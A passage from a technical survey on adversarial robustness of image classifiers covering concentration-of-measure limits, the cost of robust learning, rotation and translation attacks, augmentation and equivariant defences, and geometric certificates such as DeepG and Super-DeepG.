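Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the guarantee for each image with one that holds on average over future images. Their test, which takes little compute, adds noise to an image once, runs the classifier and approves the prediction if its score exceeds a threshold. The guarantee is that, on average, an attacker can change the prediction and still get approval on at most 5% of future images.

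To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and look at those it rejects. They then choose the lowest threshold at which the cheap test rarely approves such images. "Rarely" has to mean less than 5%, because an attack can raise the approval rate. The smoothing formula limits the increase, so the target for clean images is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

With σ = 0.5, the target is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. The last is too small to establish with 500 images, because a single possible failure among 501 is 0.2%. The table shows the effect for a smoothed ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

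| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy, 2,000 passes | Cheap test, 51 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none |

The system uses 50 of the 51 passes to choose the class and the other to decide whether to approve the image. The last column shows how many images the system both classifies correctly and approves, so it is not certified accuracy in the usual sense.

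The 5% limit is a share of all images, not of approved ones. At a radius of 0.14 the test approves 56% of images, so nearly one in eleven approvals could be false without violating the guarantee. In the experiment, the test approved 2.29% of images without support from the full certificate, though some of those may still have been safe. The errors can also concentrate in one class, so a road-sign system could satisfy the guarantee while regularly approving attacked stop signs, if stop signs were rare enough.

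Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method where occasional errors are tolerable, such as in monitoring or auditing large datasets. The system can also run the full certificate whenever the faster test rejects an image. At a radius of 0.14, this reduces the average number of passes from 2,000 to 829, but the images that the faster test accepts still have only the average guarantee.

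## Limits set by high-dimensional geometry and by learning

The best CIFAR-10 classifiers still fail on about a quarter of test images when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255. Some researchers have argued that such failures are unavoidable when inputs have many dimensions. Their argument starts with the error set E, the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong. Its measure μ(E), the probability that a random input lies in E, is the ordinary error rate. The expansion of E by r contains every input within distance r of E. An attacker with budget r can turn exactly those inputs into errors, so the measure of the expansion is the error rate under attack.

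Here an attack succeeds only if the classifier's label for the changed input differs from that input's true class. Robust risk compares the classifier's label with the original input's label instead. The two definitions agree as long as small changes preserve the true class. The argument doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, because its error set is empty.

### Concentration of measure on the sphere

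If inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a unit sphere in d dimensions, the squares of their d coordinates add up to 1. Each coordinate therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d, and its distribution is nearly normal when d is large. For d = 3,072, the standard deviation is 0.018, so about 95% of the surface lies within 0.035 of the plane through the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the same band covers 3.5% of the surface. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set that isn't too small.

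A defender would want all the errors in one cap, the part of the sphere above some latitude, to keep them as far as possible from other inputs. Caps expand most slowly of all sets with the same measure. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) use this fact in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* to limit how far any classifier's errors can be from other inputs.

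Take an error rate of 1% and d = 3,072. A normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so a cap with 1% of the surface begins at a height of 2.33/√d = 0.042. A typical point lies near the equator and is therefore only about 0.04 from the cap. Expanding the cap by r covers a share of the sphere equal to

Φ(−2.33 + r√d).

This is 50% at r = 0.042 and 99% at r = 0.084, although two random points are about 1.41 apart. If images' colour values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, a comparable change would be about 2.7 brightness steps per value.

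The typical distance from an input to the nearest error grows very slowly as the error rate falls. Doubling that distance to 0.084 would require cutting the error rate from one in 100 inputs to about one in 600,000.

### Error sets smaller than one half

Textbooks usually state the theorem for sets that cover at least half the sphere. Expanding such a set by r leaves at most about √(π/8)·exp(−dr²/2) of the surface uncovered. An error set of 1% is too small for that version. The calculation above is still valid because caps expand more slowly than other sets of the same size, whatever that size is, as *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) notes.

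Many other spaces have no such exact result, but the argument in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) requires only the version for large sets. Let α(r) be the largest share of the space that can remain outside a set of measure at least one half after that set is expanded by a distance r.

1. Suppose μ(E) is greater than α(r), but expanding E by r covers at most half the space. The uncovered part S then has measure at least one half.
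2. Expanding S by r leaves out at most α(r), which is too little to leave out all of E. Some point of S must therefore lie within r of E. But S contains only points farther away than that, so the supposition is false and the expansion of E covers more than half the space.
3. The usual theorem now applies to the expanded set, and a second expansion reaches almost everything.

For the 1% error set, this argument guarantees that an expansion of 0.052 covers half the sphere, compared with 0.042 from the exact result. The bound is looser, but the argument works in any concentrated space. For example, if an input consists of d independent entries, changing a number of them proportional to √d is enough to reach an error from almost any input. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can also find such changes in polynomial time.

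### The concentric-spheres experiment

Gilmer and colleagues tested the theory on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point lies on. Comparing the point's distance from the origin with 1.15 always gives the right answer.

"Adversarial Spheres" (Gilmer et al., 2018) describes a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points to tell two concentric high-dimensional spheres apart. The network made no errors on 20 million new points. The paper then reports a PGD attack that started from random points on the inner sphere and stayed on that sphere, so the true class couldn't change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

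Geometry alone doesn't force the errors to be quite that close. If one point in 10 million were an error and the errors formed a cap, they would be about 0.23 away, and rarer errors could be farther. But the team also trained 60 networks of three designs, and whenever the error rate was large enough to measure, the distance was close to the maximum that geometry allows.

A simpler network helps explain how such rare errors can be so close. After rotating the input, it computes a weighted sum of the 500 squared coordinates and compares it with 1. It classifies every point correctly if all the weights lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors in 20 million tests, yet well over half of its weights were outside that range. On a random point, the effects of those weights average out, but an attacker can shift the point towards coordinates where they don't. With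 unlimited training data, every weight was within the range and no adversarial examples remained.

### Results for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, drop the assumption that the classifier makes mistakes, and count any change away from the original label as a success. Their inputs fill the cube of images with values between 0 and 1. Suppose that a class is nowhere more than U times as dense as a uniform distribution, and that the classifier assigns at most half the cube to it. A random member of the class is then either misclassified or within ℓ2 distance ε of an adversarial example with probability at least

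1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

This corrected formula comes from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3% in any dimension, while two random points in 3,072 dimensions are about 22.6 apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that targeting a particular class requires little extra distance. If the classifier assigns a thousandth of the cube to the target class, the attacker needs at most about 1.5 more in ℓ2 distance, however large d is.

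The result is much weaker for ℓ∞. If a classifier only checks whether one colour value is above 0.5, and the inputs are uniformly distributed, the pixel attacker can change its answer on just 6.3% of them. Shafahi and colleagues point out that sets defined by a threshold on one value nearly match their bound, so a better proof wouldn't strengthen it much.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes instead that a smooth generator turns a list of m random Gaussian numbers into an image. If a change of size t in the list changes the image by at most Lt, and no class has more than half the images, then over 80% of images are within 2L of one that the classifier labels differently. For large m, that distance can be tiny compared with the typical size of an image, which grows like √m. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small changes can fool people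 too, or natural images don't come from a smooth generator with many inputs.

### Why real images may escape

These results depend on the classes being spread out. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) gives a counterexample on the sphere. The points of one class have distances from a chosen pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. In high dimension, almost all of the second class is near the equator, far from the first. A flat boundary around the pole therefore separates them robustly, and an attacker with a budget of 0.01 succeeds on only about 10% of the first class and almost none of the second. The first class is so dense near the pole that the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no useful bound.

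Pal and colleagues also prove that robust classification requires some concentration of this kind. If a classifier has robust error of at most δ against ℓ2 changes of size ε, at least one class must have a fraction 1 − δ of its members in a region whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−dε).

Real images seem to meet this condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted boxes around image classes and found that the volumes shrank at least exponentially with d, which makes the bound for the cube useless at realistic attack sizes. The volumes are rough estimates, because they had to create most of the images by altering a much smaller set of originals.

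Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched for an error set that expands slowly and found one that contains about 5% of CIFAR-10 images and grows to only 6.3% under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. Concentration alone would therefore allow a classifier with 5% ordinary error to reach about 93.7% robust accuracy, whereas the best current models reach 75%. This doesn't mean that anyone can train such a classifier. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the limit may be unrealistic because the calculation ignores the labels.

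Higher resolution seems to help attackers, although the reason is unclear. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared the most robust of 16 models at each image size. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change per value needed to fool the model on 90% of images fell about sixfold for food photographs and more than twentyfold for AI-generated pictures. But the larger images have 39 times as many values, so the total ℓ2 size of the attack increased. Shafahi and colleagues had earlier enlarged handwritten digits by repeating each pixel. They proved that this leaves the best possible robustness per pixel unchanged, yet networks trained without a defence became easier to fool, so the added vulnerability came from the training, at least in that case.

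The argument also relies on a norm, which is a poor measure of similarity. Zhao thinks high-dimensional geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Robust learning can need more examples

Even if a robust classifier exists, the training data may not be enough to find it. Suppose each input has 10,000 features. Each feature has mean +1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 5. Which class has mean +1 varies by feature, and the learner doesn't know which it is. The attacker may change every feature by 0.5, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation.

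A classifier that knows the 10,000 signs can add up the evidence and almost never fail, even under attack. A learner with a single labelled example can use that example's values as weights. This gives 99.99% accuracy on clean inputs but practically 0% under attack, because the noise in the weights gives the attacker thousands of irrelevant features to exploit. Averaging ten examples raises accuracy under attack to about 99.5%.

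Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robustness can require far more training examples than ordinary accuracy, whatever the learning method. In a Gaussian model whose noise grows like the fourth root of the dimension d, one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, but robustness to a fixed ℓ∞ change requires at least a constant times √d/log d examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) lists this gap among the main explanations for adversarial examples, alongside the computational obstacle that Bubeck and colleagues identified.

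### Robust learning can be computationally hard

Zhao summarizes a theorem showing that, for some problems, no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find a robust classifier, even though one exists, the data are sufficient to identify it, and ordinary learning is easy. Statistical-query algorithms can obtain approximate averages over the data but can't access individual examples, which broadly describes gradient-based training.

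For example, suppose an input has 3,071 random values, each 0 or 1, and the label indicates whether a secret subset of them contains an odd or even number of ones. One extra value reveals the label because it is 0.01 for odd and −0.01 for even. The attacker may change every value by 0.01.

Ordinary learning is trivial, since the classifier can read the extra value. But the attacker can set that value to zero, so a robust classifier has to round the other values and count the 1s in the secret subset. A statistical-query algorithm relies on averages over the data, which give almost no information about which of the 2^3071 subsets is the right one, so it would need exponentially many averages. An algorithm that can inspect individual examples can treat each one as an equation and solve for the subset after seeing slightly more than 3,071 examples. The theorem therefore rules out a broad family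 of methods, but not every efficient algorithm.

### Classes that overlap within ε

More data and computing power can't make a classifier both perfectly accurate and robust if the classes are too close together. Suppose 95% of images show dogs and 5% show cats, and every image of one animal is within ε of an image of the other. A classifier that labels every clean image correctly has a robust accuracy of 0%, because the attacker can always replace a dog with a nearby cat, or the reverse. A classifier that always answers "dog" has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. This conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on judging the changed image by its original label.

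If the nearest dog and cat examples are between ε and 2ε apart, a classifier can label both correctly but can protect only one against perturbations of size up to ε. The same limit applies to certificates.

Pal and colleagues prove a converse. Suppose each class has a region that contains all but a share δ of its members, and at most a share γ of any class lies within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. The proof shows that this classifier exists but gives no practical way to learn it.

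### What a defender can change

The geometric theorems depend on how the data are represented. On the concentric spheres, a defender can replace the 500 coordinates with a single number, the length of the input. A change of size r alters the length by at most r, so a classifier that compares the length with 1.15 resists every change smaller than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses the training points to derive a similar feature that is nearly constant on each sphere.

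A new representation helps only if it doesn't magnify the attacker's changes too much, which a small Lipschitz constant would ensure. Rounding colour values to 16 levels doesn't meet this condition.

Shafahi and colleagues suggest letting the classifier answer "don't know". This breaks the theorem's assumption that every input gets a class, and allows the labelled regions to be small and far apart. An attacker can still force the classifier to answer "don't know".

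The theorem depends on the distance chosen, since a set that expands quickly in ℓ2 may expand slowly in ℓ∞. What the attacker can do doesn't depend on that choice, so a proof for ℓ∞ changes may not cover a rotated sign.

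## Rotations, translations and other geometric attacks

A geometric attacker doesn't choose new pixel values. The attacker chooses a parameter κ, such as an angle, and a fixed procedure computes the new image from it. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, write the value of the pixel at position (i, j) in the new image as

p(i, j) = I(Tκ⁻¹(i, j)).

The transformation Tκ moves points of the original image to new positions. For each pixel of the new image, the inverse Tκ⁻¹ finds the point in the original that ends up there. Working backwards gives every new pixel exactly one value, whereas moving the old pixels forwards would leave gaps. The source point usually falls between pixels, so the function I interpolates the value from nearby pixels.

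For a rotation by κ, with positions (u, v) measured from the centre of the image, the source point is

u′ = u cos κ + v sin κ, v′ = −u sin κ + v cos κ.

Bilinear interpolation, the most common kind, then computes

I(u′, v′) = Σ x(k, l) · max(0, 1 − |u′ − k|) · max(0, 1 − |v′ − l|),

where the sum runs over all pixels (k, l) of the original image x. At most four pixels have a weight above zero.

Suppose the attacker rotates an image by 10 degrees. The new pixel at (10, 0) takes its value from the point (9.85, −1.74). The nearest original pixel, at (10, −2), gets a weight of 62.5%, and its three neighbours get 22.3%, 11.2% and 4.0%. If the nearest pixel is white (1) and the other three are black (0), the new value is 0.625.

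### The permitted sets

Other geometric attacks use the same procedure with a different source point.

| Attack | Source point for the pixel at (u, v) | Example of a permitted set |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | As above | κ from −10 to 10 degrees |
| Translation | (u − a, v − b) | a and b each from −3 to 3 pixels |
| Scaling | (u/s, v/s) | s from 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Shear | (u − cv, v) | c from −0.1 to 0.1 |
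| Perspective change | ((h1u + h2v + h3)/D, (h4u + h5v + h6)/D), where D = h7u + h8v + 1 | Each of the eight numbers within a fixed range |
| Deformation field | (u + a, v + b), with a separate a and b for every pixel | No displacement longer than a fixed distance |

Moving the camera to one side of a flat sign produces a perspective change. An attacker can also combine transformations. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) combines them by chaining their formulas, so scaling, rotating and then shearing an image takes three parameters.

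A deformation field has two parameters per pixel, or 2,048 for an image of 32 × 32 pixels, far more than a rotation or translation. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), Xiao and colleagues search for a field that fools the classifier. They penalize local distortion but set no limit on it, so there is no fixed set of permitted deformations against which to measure robust accuracy. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) defines such a set by limiting how far any pixel can move. This limit alone still lets neighbouring pixels move in opposite directions, which can scramble fine detail such as lettering.

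### Why norm balls miss these attacks

Shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes the values along it from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. If the edge runs from top to bottom of a 32 × 32 colour image, 96 values change. The shift has an ℓ∞ size of 1 and an ℓ2 size of 9.8, while the pixel attacker is limited to 0.031 and 1.74 respectively. With bilinear interpolation, the pixel attacker can reproduce shifts of this edge only up to about 1/32 of a pixel.

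Rotation moves pixels more the further they are from the centre. On a 224 × 224 image, a one-degree rotation moves a point 112 pixels from the centre by about two pixels.

A larger ball wouldn't solve the problem. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey image, so no classifier could be robust on images of two different classes.

### The first large experiments

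Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested standard networks against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of about 10% of the image's width. That is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. They filled the empty areas with black and compared four ways of choosing the angle and the two shifts:

- one random choice;
- the worst of ten random choices;
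- 200 steps of PGD on the three parameters;
- a grid of 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random choice | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search (PGD) | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random guess. They did not lower the accuracy of an ImageNet network trained on randomly rotated and shifted images, which stayed at 66%. This was surprising because gradient search is the standard method for pixel attacks.

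Engstrom and colleagues plot the loss against the angle and the shift to explain why a gradient search can miss the rotations and translations that fool a network. The plots have many local maxima where the search can get stuck, and some have large flat areas where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fool a network are often scattered, with safe angles between them. An attacker who can change thousands of pixel values can usually find some way to keep raising the loss, but one who can change only the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts probably has few ways to get past a local maximum.

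A grid search is also feasible because there are so few parameters. But the grid's angles are two degrees apart and its ImageNet shifts are 12 pixels apart, so it can miss failures in between. The accuracies measured on the grid are therefore upper estimates of worst-case accuracy, and only a proof can rule out failures at every angle in a range.

The networks still failed when rotation pushed no part of the image out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole image and trained new networks on the padded images, but accuracy under the grid attack was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and fell to 15.4% on ImageNet. Adversarial training against pixel changes didn't help much either, with 6.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

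### Tests on newer models

Newer models are trained on much more data, but small shifts still change some of their predictions. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) took 224 × 224 crops from slightly larger ImageNet photographs and moved the crop to imitate a small turn of the camera. They used 1,000 photographs in which the object stays inside every crop. The table shows how often at least one permitted shift changed the predicted class.

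| Model | Shifts of up to 1 pixel | Shifts of up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| open-CLIP, trained on two billion captioned images | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2, trained on a very large unlabelled collection | 6.6% | 15.8% |

More data evidently doesn't guarantee stability, although the comparison with open-CLIP is rough because its classes came from a different kind of classifier. Shifman and Weiss also report that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the internal representation of about 40% of images in such models. The 40% figure comes from a stricter test, in which a representation counts as changed if a different image becomes the most similar of 1,300 from the same class. Two images that are almost equally similar can swap places without much effect on a classifier.

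*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images. At least one of two rotations changed the answer of a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on 16.6% of images. Average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because, in 6,986 trials with rotated images, 390 correct answers became wrong but 262 wrong answers became correct. An attacker who can choose the angle can avoid rotations that correct the model's answers, so the drop in average accuracy understates the damage they could do.

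Wani and colleagues also found that larger models were no more stable than smaller ones. But that comparison combines geometric changes with misleading text written on the image, the most disruptive change they tried.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, could tell if one image might be a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2 recognized 99.0% of rotated photographs but only 70.2% of rotated handwritten characters. The test involved matching images, not attacking a model, and the photographs and characters were rotated by different angles. The gap still suggests that GPT-5.2 did well on photographs partly because it recognized the objects and didn't need to compare their shapes.

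### Training on transformed images

The simplest defence is augmentation, which applies a random permitted transformation to each training image. Worst-of-k training, which is closer to adversarial training, applies k random transformations to each image, runs the network on all the results, and trains on the one with the highest loss. Engstrom and colleagues used k = 10, which made training about six times slower. Searching a full grid at every step could have made it hundreds of times slower.

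They also tried voting at test time. The system makes several copies of the input, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the most common prediction.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid attack | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| Voting only | 80.4% | 7.9% | 73.2% | 40.2% |
| Augmentation | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
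| Worst-of-10 training | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |
| Worst-of-10 training and voting | 93.4% | 77.3% | 74.9% | 56.5% |

Augmentation helped a lot on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it lowered clean accuracy by ten points and raised accuracy under attack by only 1.5 points. Worst-of-10 training raised ImageNet accuracy under attack by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy. One likely reason is that augmentation lowers the average loss over all transformations, so failures at a few angles hardly affect training, but an attacker will choose those angles.

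Azulay and Weiss distinguish full from partial translation invariance in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018). A fully invariant system gives the same answer wherever any pattern appears, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns similar to those in its training data. This suggests another limit of augmentation, which can teach partial invariance but can't guarantee full invariance.

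Voting helps when the failures are scattered, because most copies are then at angles the network classifies correctly. It works badly if the network can't handle transformed images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, voting lowered an undefended network's accuracy under the grid attack from 26.0% to 18.8%. If the attacker has already turned the image by 30 degrees, some copies will be at 45 degrees, outside the range used in training. Training on rotations of up to 40 degrees and slightly larger shifts raised the best CIFAR-10 result to 81.5%. Voting resembles randomized smoothing but doesn't provide a certificate.

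### Equivariant networks

A network can also have the symmetry built in. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, call a function f equivariant if

f(g·x) = ρ(g)f(x)

for every transformation g in a chosen group. Transforming the input then changes the output in a known way, ρ(g). If the output doesn't change at all, f is invariant.

A convolution is equivariant to translation because it applies the same filter at every position, so moving the input moves the output by the same amount. Averaging the output over all positions then gives an invariant result. Group convolutions extend this to other transformations, for example by applying each filter at four orientations, 90 degrees apart. A quarter turn of the image then rotates the four outputs and changes their order, and averaging over positions and orientations removes both effects.

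*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites evidence that rotation-equivariant networks are much less vulnerable to geometric attacks. Wang and colleagues also report improved robustness, but against pixel attacks.

Ordinary networks can be far from equivariant even after training on a great deal of data. *What DINO saw* (2026) rotated images by 90 degrees, computed DINOv2's features, rotated the features back and used them to label the objects in each image. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 0.762 to 0.456, where 1 is perfect. A 90-degree rotation moves every pixel exactly onto another pixel's position, so interpolation can't explain the drop.

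Exact invariance can also be too strong a requirement. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) defines the orbit of an input as everything the group's transformations can turn it into. An invariant classifier must give the whole orbit one label. If a 10-degree turn never changes the answer for any image, then a second 10-degree turn can't change it either, and so on around the circle. A road-sign classifier with this property couldn't tell an arrow pointing left from an arrow pointing straight ahead. The defender only needs the label to stay the same when a real sign is turned by up to 10 degrees.

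### Discretization

Symmetries that hold exactly in theory usually hold only approximately on a grid of pixels. For example, if a layer keeps every second value to save computation, it reduces the input 0, 1, 0, 1 to 0, 0, but if the input shifts by one place, the output becomes 1, 1. This effect, called aliasing, makes ordinary convolutional networks sensitive to small shifts. Vision transformers have a similar problem, because a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch.

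Interpolation adds its own errors. Moving a sharp edge by half a pixel and then back again blurs it, turning the neighbouring values 0 and 1 into 0.25 and 0.75. Most transformations other than whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns introduce such errors.

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) describes a transformer that filters out the finest detail before discarding values. It also replaces the usual attention, which combines information from different patches, with a version whose weights come from sums over all positions. A shift moves the terms of these sums without changing the totals.

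They then let an attacker choose among 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction. The original network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9%, while the new network's fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%. With half-pixel steps, the new network's accuracy was 81.1%. It took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the original.

### Image borders

Those shifts were cyclic, so pixels leaving one side of the image reappear on the other. When a real camera moves, part of the scene disappears and something new comes into view. Shifman and Weiss tested an earlier convolutional network designed to be immune to cyclic shifts. Realistic shifts of up to one pixel changed its predicted class on 2.7% of images, and shifts of up to nine pixels changed it on 12.3%.

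Rotating a square image by 10 degrees pushes about 7% of it out of the frame and leaves empty corners, and what fills them can affect a network's accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on transformed images with the gaps filled in black. It kept 59.9% accuracy under a grid attack that also used black, but accuracy fell to 40.6% when the attack filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture.

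Shifman and Weiss reduce the effect of borders by classifying only part of the image. Their method scores every 140 × 140 crop of a 224 × 224 image with a fixed formula and passes the highest-scoring crop to the network. If the same crop still scores highest after a shift, the network receives identical input.

A crop of this size has 85 possible positions in each direction. Shifts of up to one pixel extend that to 87 positions, of which 83 exist in every shifted version. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, all versions choose the same crop with a probability of at least (83/87)², or 91%. For an image of width n, a crop of width k and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the bound is

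((n − k + 1 − 2Δ)/(n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

With DINOv2, Shifman and Weiss measured a better result than the bound requires. The share of images whose predicted class stayed the same under every one-pixel shift rose from 93.5% to 98.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. But the bound drops to 42% for nine-pixel shifts. It is an average over images, so it doesn't certify individual predictions, and it covers only whole-pixel shifts.

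*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to rotations, lighting changes and other transformations. The system tries many transformed versions of an input and keeps the one that large pretrained models rate as most typical. It works with existing models without retraining, but it gives an attacker a second target, because an input that makes the system choose a misleading version can still cause an error.

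## Certificates against geometric attacks

A certificate against a geometric attack must cover every value of κ in the permitted range. Deterministic methods enclose all transformed images in a region that a network verifier can handle. Other methods extend randomized smoothing, ideally by adding noise to κ instead of the pixels.

### DeepG's three steps

As an image turns, the value p(κ) of each pixel follows an irregular curve, because light and dark parts of the original pass through it. DeepG, which Mislav Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, encloses each curve between two straight lines:

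aκ + b ≤ p(κ) ≤ a′κ + b′.

A verifier can use linear bound propagation to carry these lines through the network and check that the margin stays positive. As in CROWN, sloping lines can give tighter results than constant bounds, in this case because all pixels share the same κ.

Suppose a pixel has the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 at 0, 1 and 2 degrees. DeepG finds its lower line as follows.

1. Fit a line to the samples. The line must not pass above any sampled value, and its average gap to them should be as small as possible. Here the answer is 0.2 + 0.2κ, which touches the first and last samples and passes 0.1 below the middle one. Between the samples, the pixel's value could still dip below the line.
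2. Bound the slope of the gap. The formulas for rotation and interpolation limit how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change. Suppose that limit is 0.4 per degree.
3. Shift the line until it is sound. DeepG cuts the range into pieces and computes the gap at the middle of each. If two one-degree pieces have gaps of 0.06 and 0.07, the gap can't fall below 0.06 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.14 anywhere, so lowering the line by 0.14 makes it valid. DeepG then keeps halving the piece with the lowest bound, which reduces the shift. With pieces of 0.1 degrees, the allowance for the slope is only 0.02.

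A wide range of angles needs several sets of lines, one for each interval. A CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 × 2 × 20 = 122,880 lines to cover rotations of up to 10 degrees either way in one-degree intervals. DeepG fits each line with a general-purpose optimization program.

### Super-DeepG

Super-DeepG (Cohen et al., 2026) replaces the slow steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. The best line must touch at least one sample, because otherwise raising it would shrink the gap. Super-DeepG therefore computes the best slope for a line through each sample and keeps the best line overall, and ten samples were enough.

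For the shift, it checks N equal pieces in one pass instead of halving them one by one. If the interval has width w and the slope limit is L, keeping the allowance below ε takes

N ≥ Lw/(2ε).

In the example above, with ε = 0.02, that gives 20 pieces.

The table shows results for the first 100 test images of each dataset. The networks have only four or five layers.

| Dataset and transformation | Clean accuracy | Certified by DeepG | Certified by Super-DeepG | Time per image |
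|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 210.7 s → 0.40 s |
| MNIST, shifts up to 1 pixel | 99% | 98% | 98% | 460.9 s → 1.34 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,389.7 s → 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248.1 s → 0.83 s |
| CIFAR-10, shear up to 2% | 72% | 69% | 69% | 278.3 s → 0.71 s |

The headline speed-up of 526 times comes from the first row. That row compares DeepG on a CPU with Super-DeepG on a GPU, so the hardware accounts for part of the speed-up. DeepG also ran more slowly in this test than in its original paper. But DeepG has no GPU version, and the redesign was meant to make one possible.

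Super-DeepG also handles a Tiny ImageNet network from the 2024 verification competition. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, and the network was not trained for geometric robustness. Super-DeepG certified 18% of images against rotations of up to 5 degrees, taking 3.73 seconds per image. The network classified 59% of images correctly without an attack.

FGV, a faster but cruder verifier by Yang and colleagues, uses constant bounds and compensates for their looseness with very narrow intervals. The source points and interpolation weights don't depend on the image, so FGV computes them once per batch. This makes it fast enough to use during training, where each step penalizes the worst output over a small random interval of κ. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached 80.5% clean accuracy, and FGV certified 63.2% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, using 100,000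 intervals per image. On the network in the table, which had no such training, FGV certified at most 23% of images, however narrow the intervals.

### Perspective changes

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend this approach to movements of the camera. A homography is the map between two views of the same flat surface, such as a road sign. If the camera turns left or right by an angle ψ (yaw), the pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, takes its value from

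u′ = f(f sin ψ + u cos ψ)/(f cos ψ − u sin ψ), v′ = fv/(f cos ψ − u sin ψ),

where f is the focal length in pixels. The division is a new difficulty, because the source point shoots off to infinity where the denominator reaches zero. In the experiments this happened only at angles of 72 degrees or more, so the slope stayed bounded over the small ranges tested.

Durand and colleagues then fit, bound and shift as before, but they bend each line once so that it follows the curve more closely. They tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images per dataset. Pitch tilts the camera up or down, and roll rotates it around its viewing direction.

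| Camera movement, 0 to 5° | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB (German road signs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 25% | 7% | 0% |

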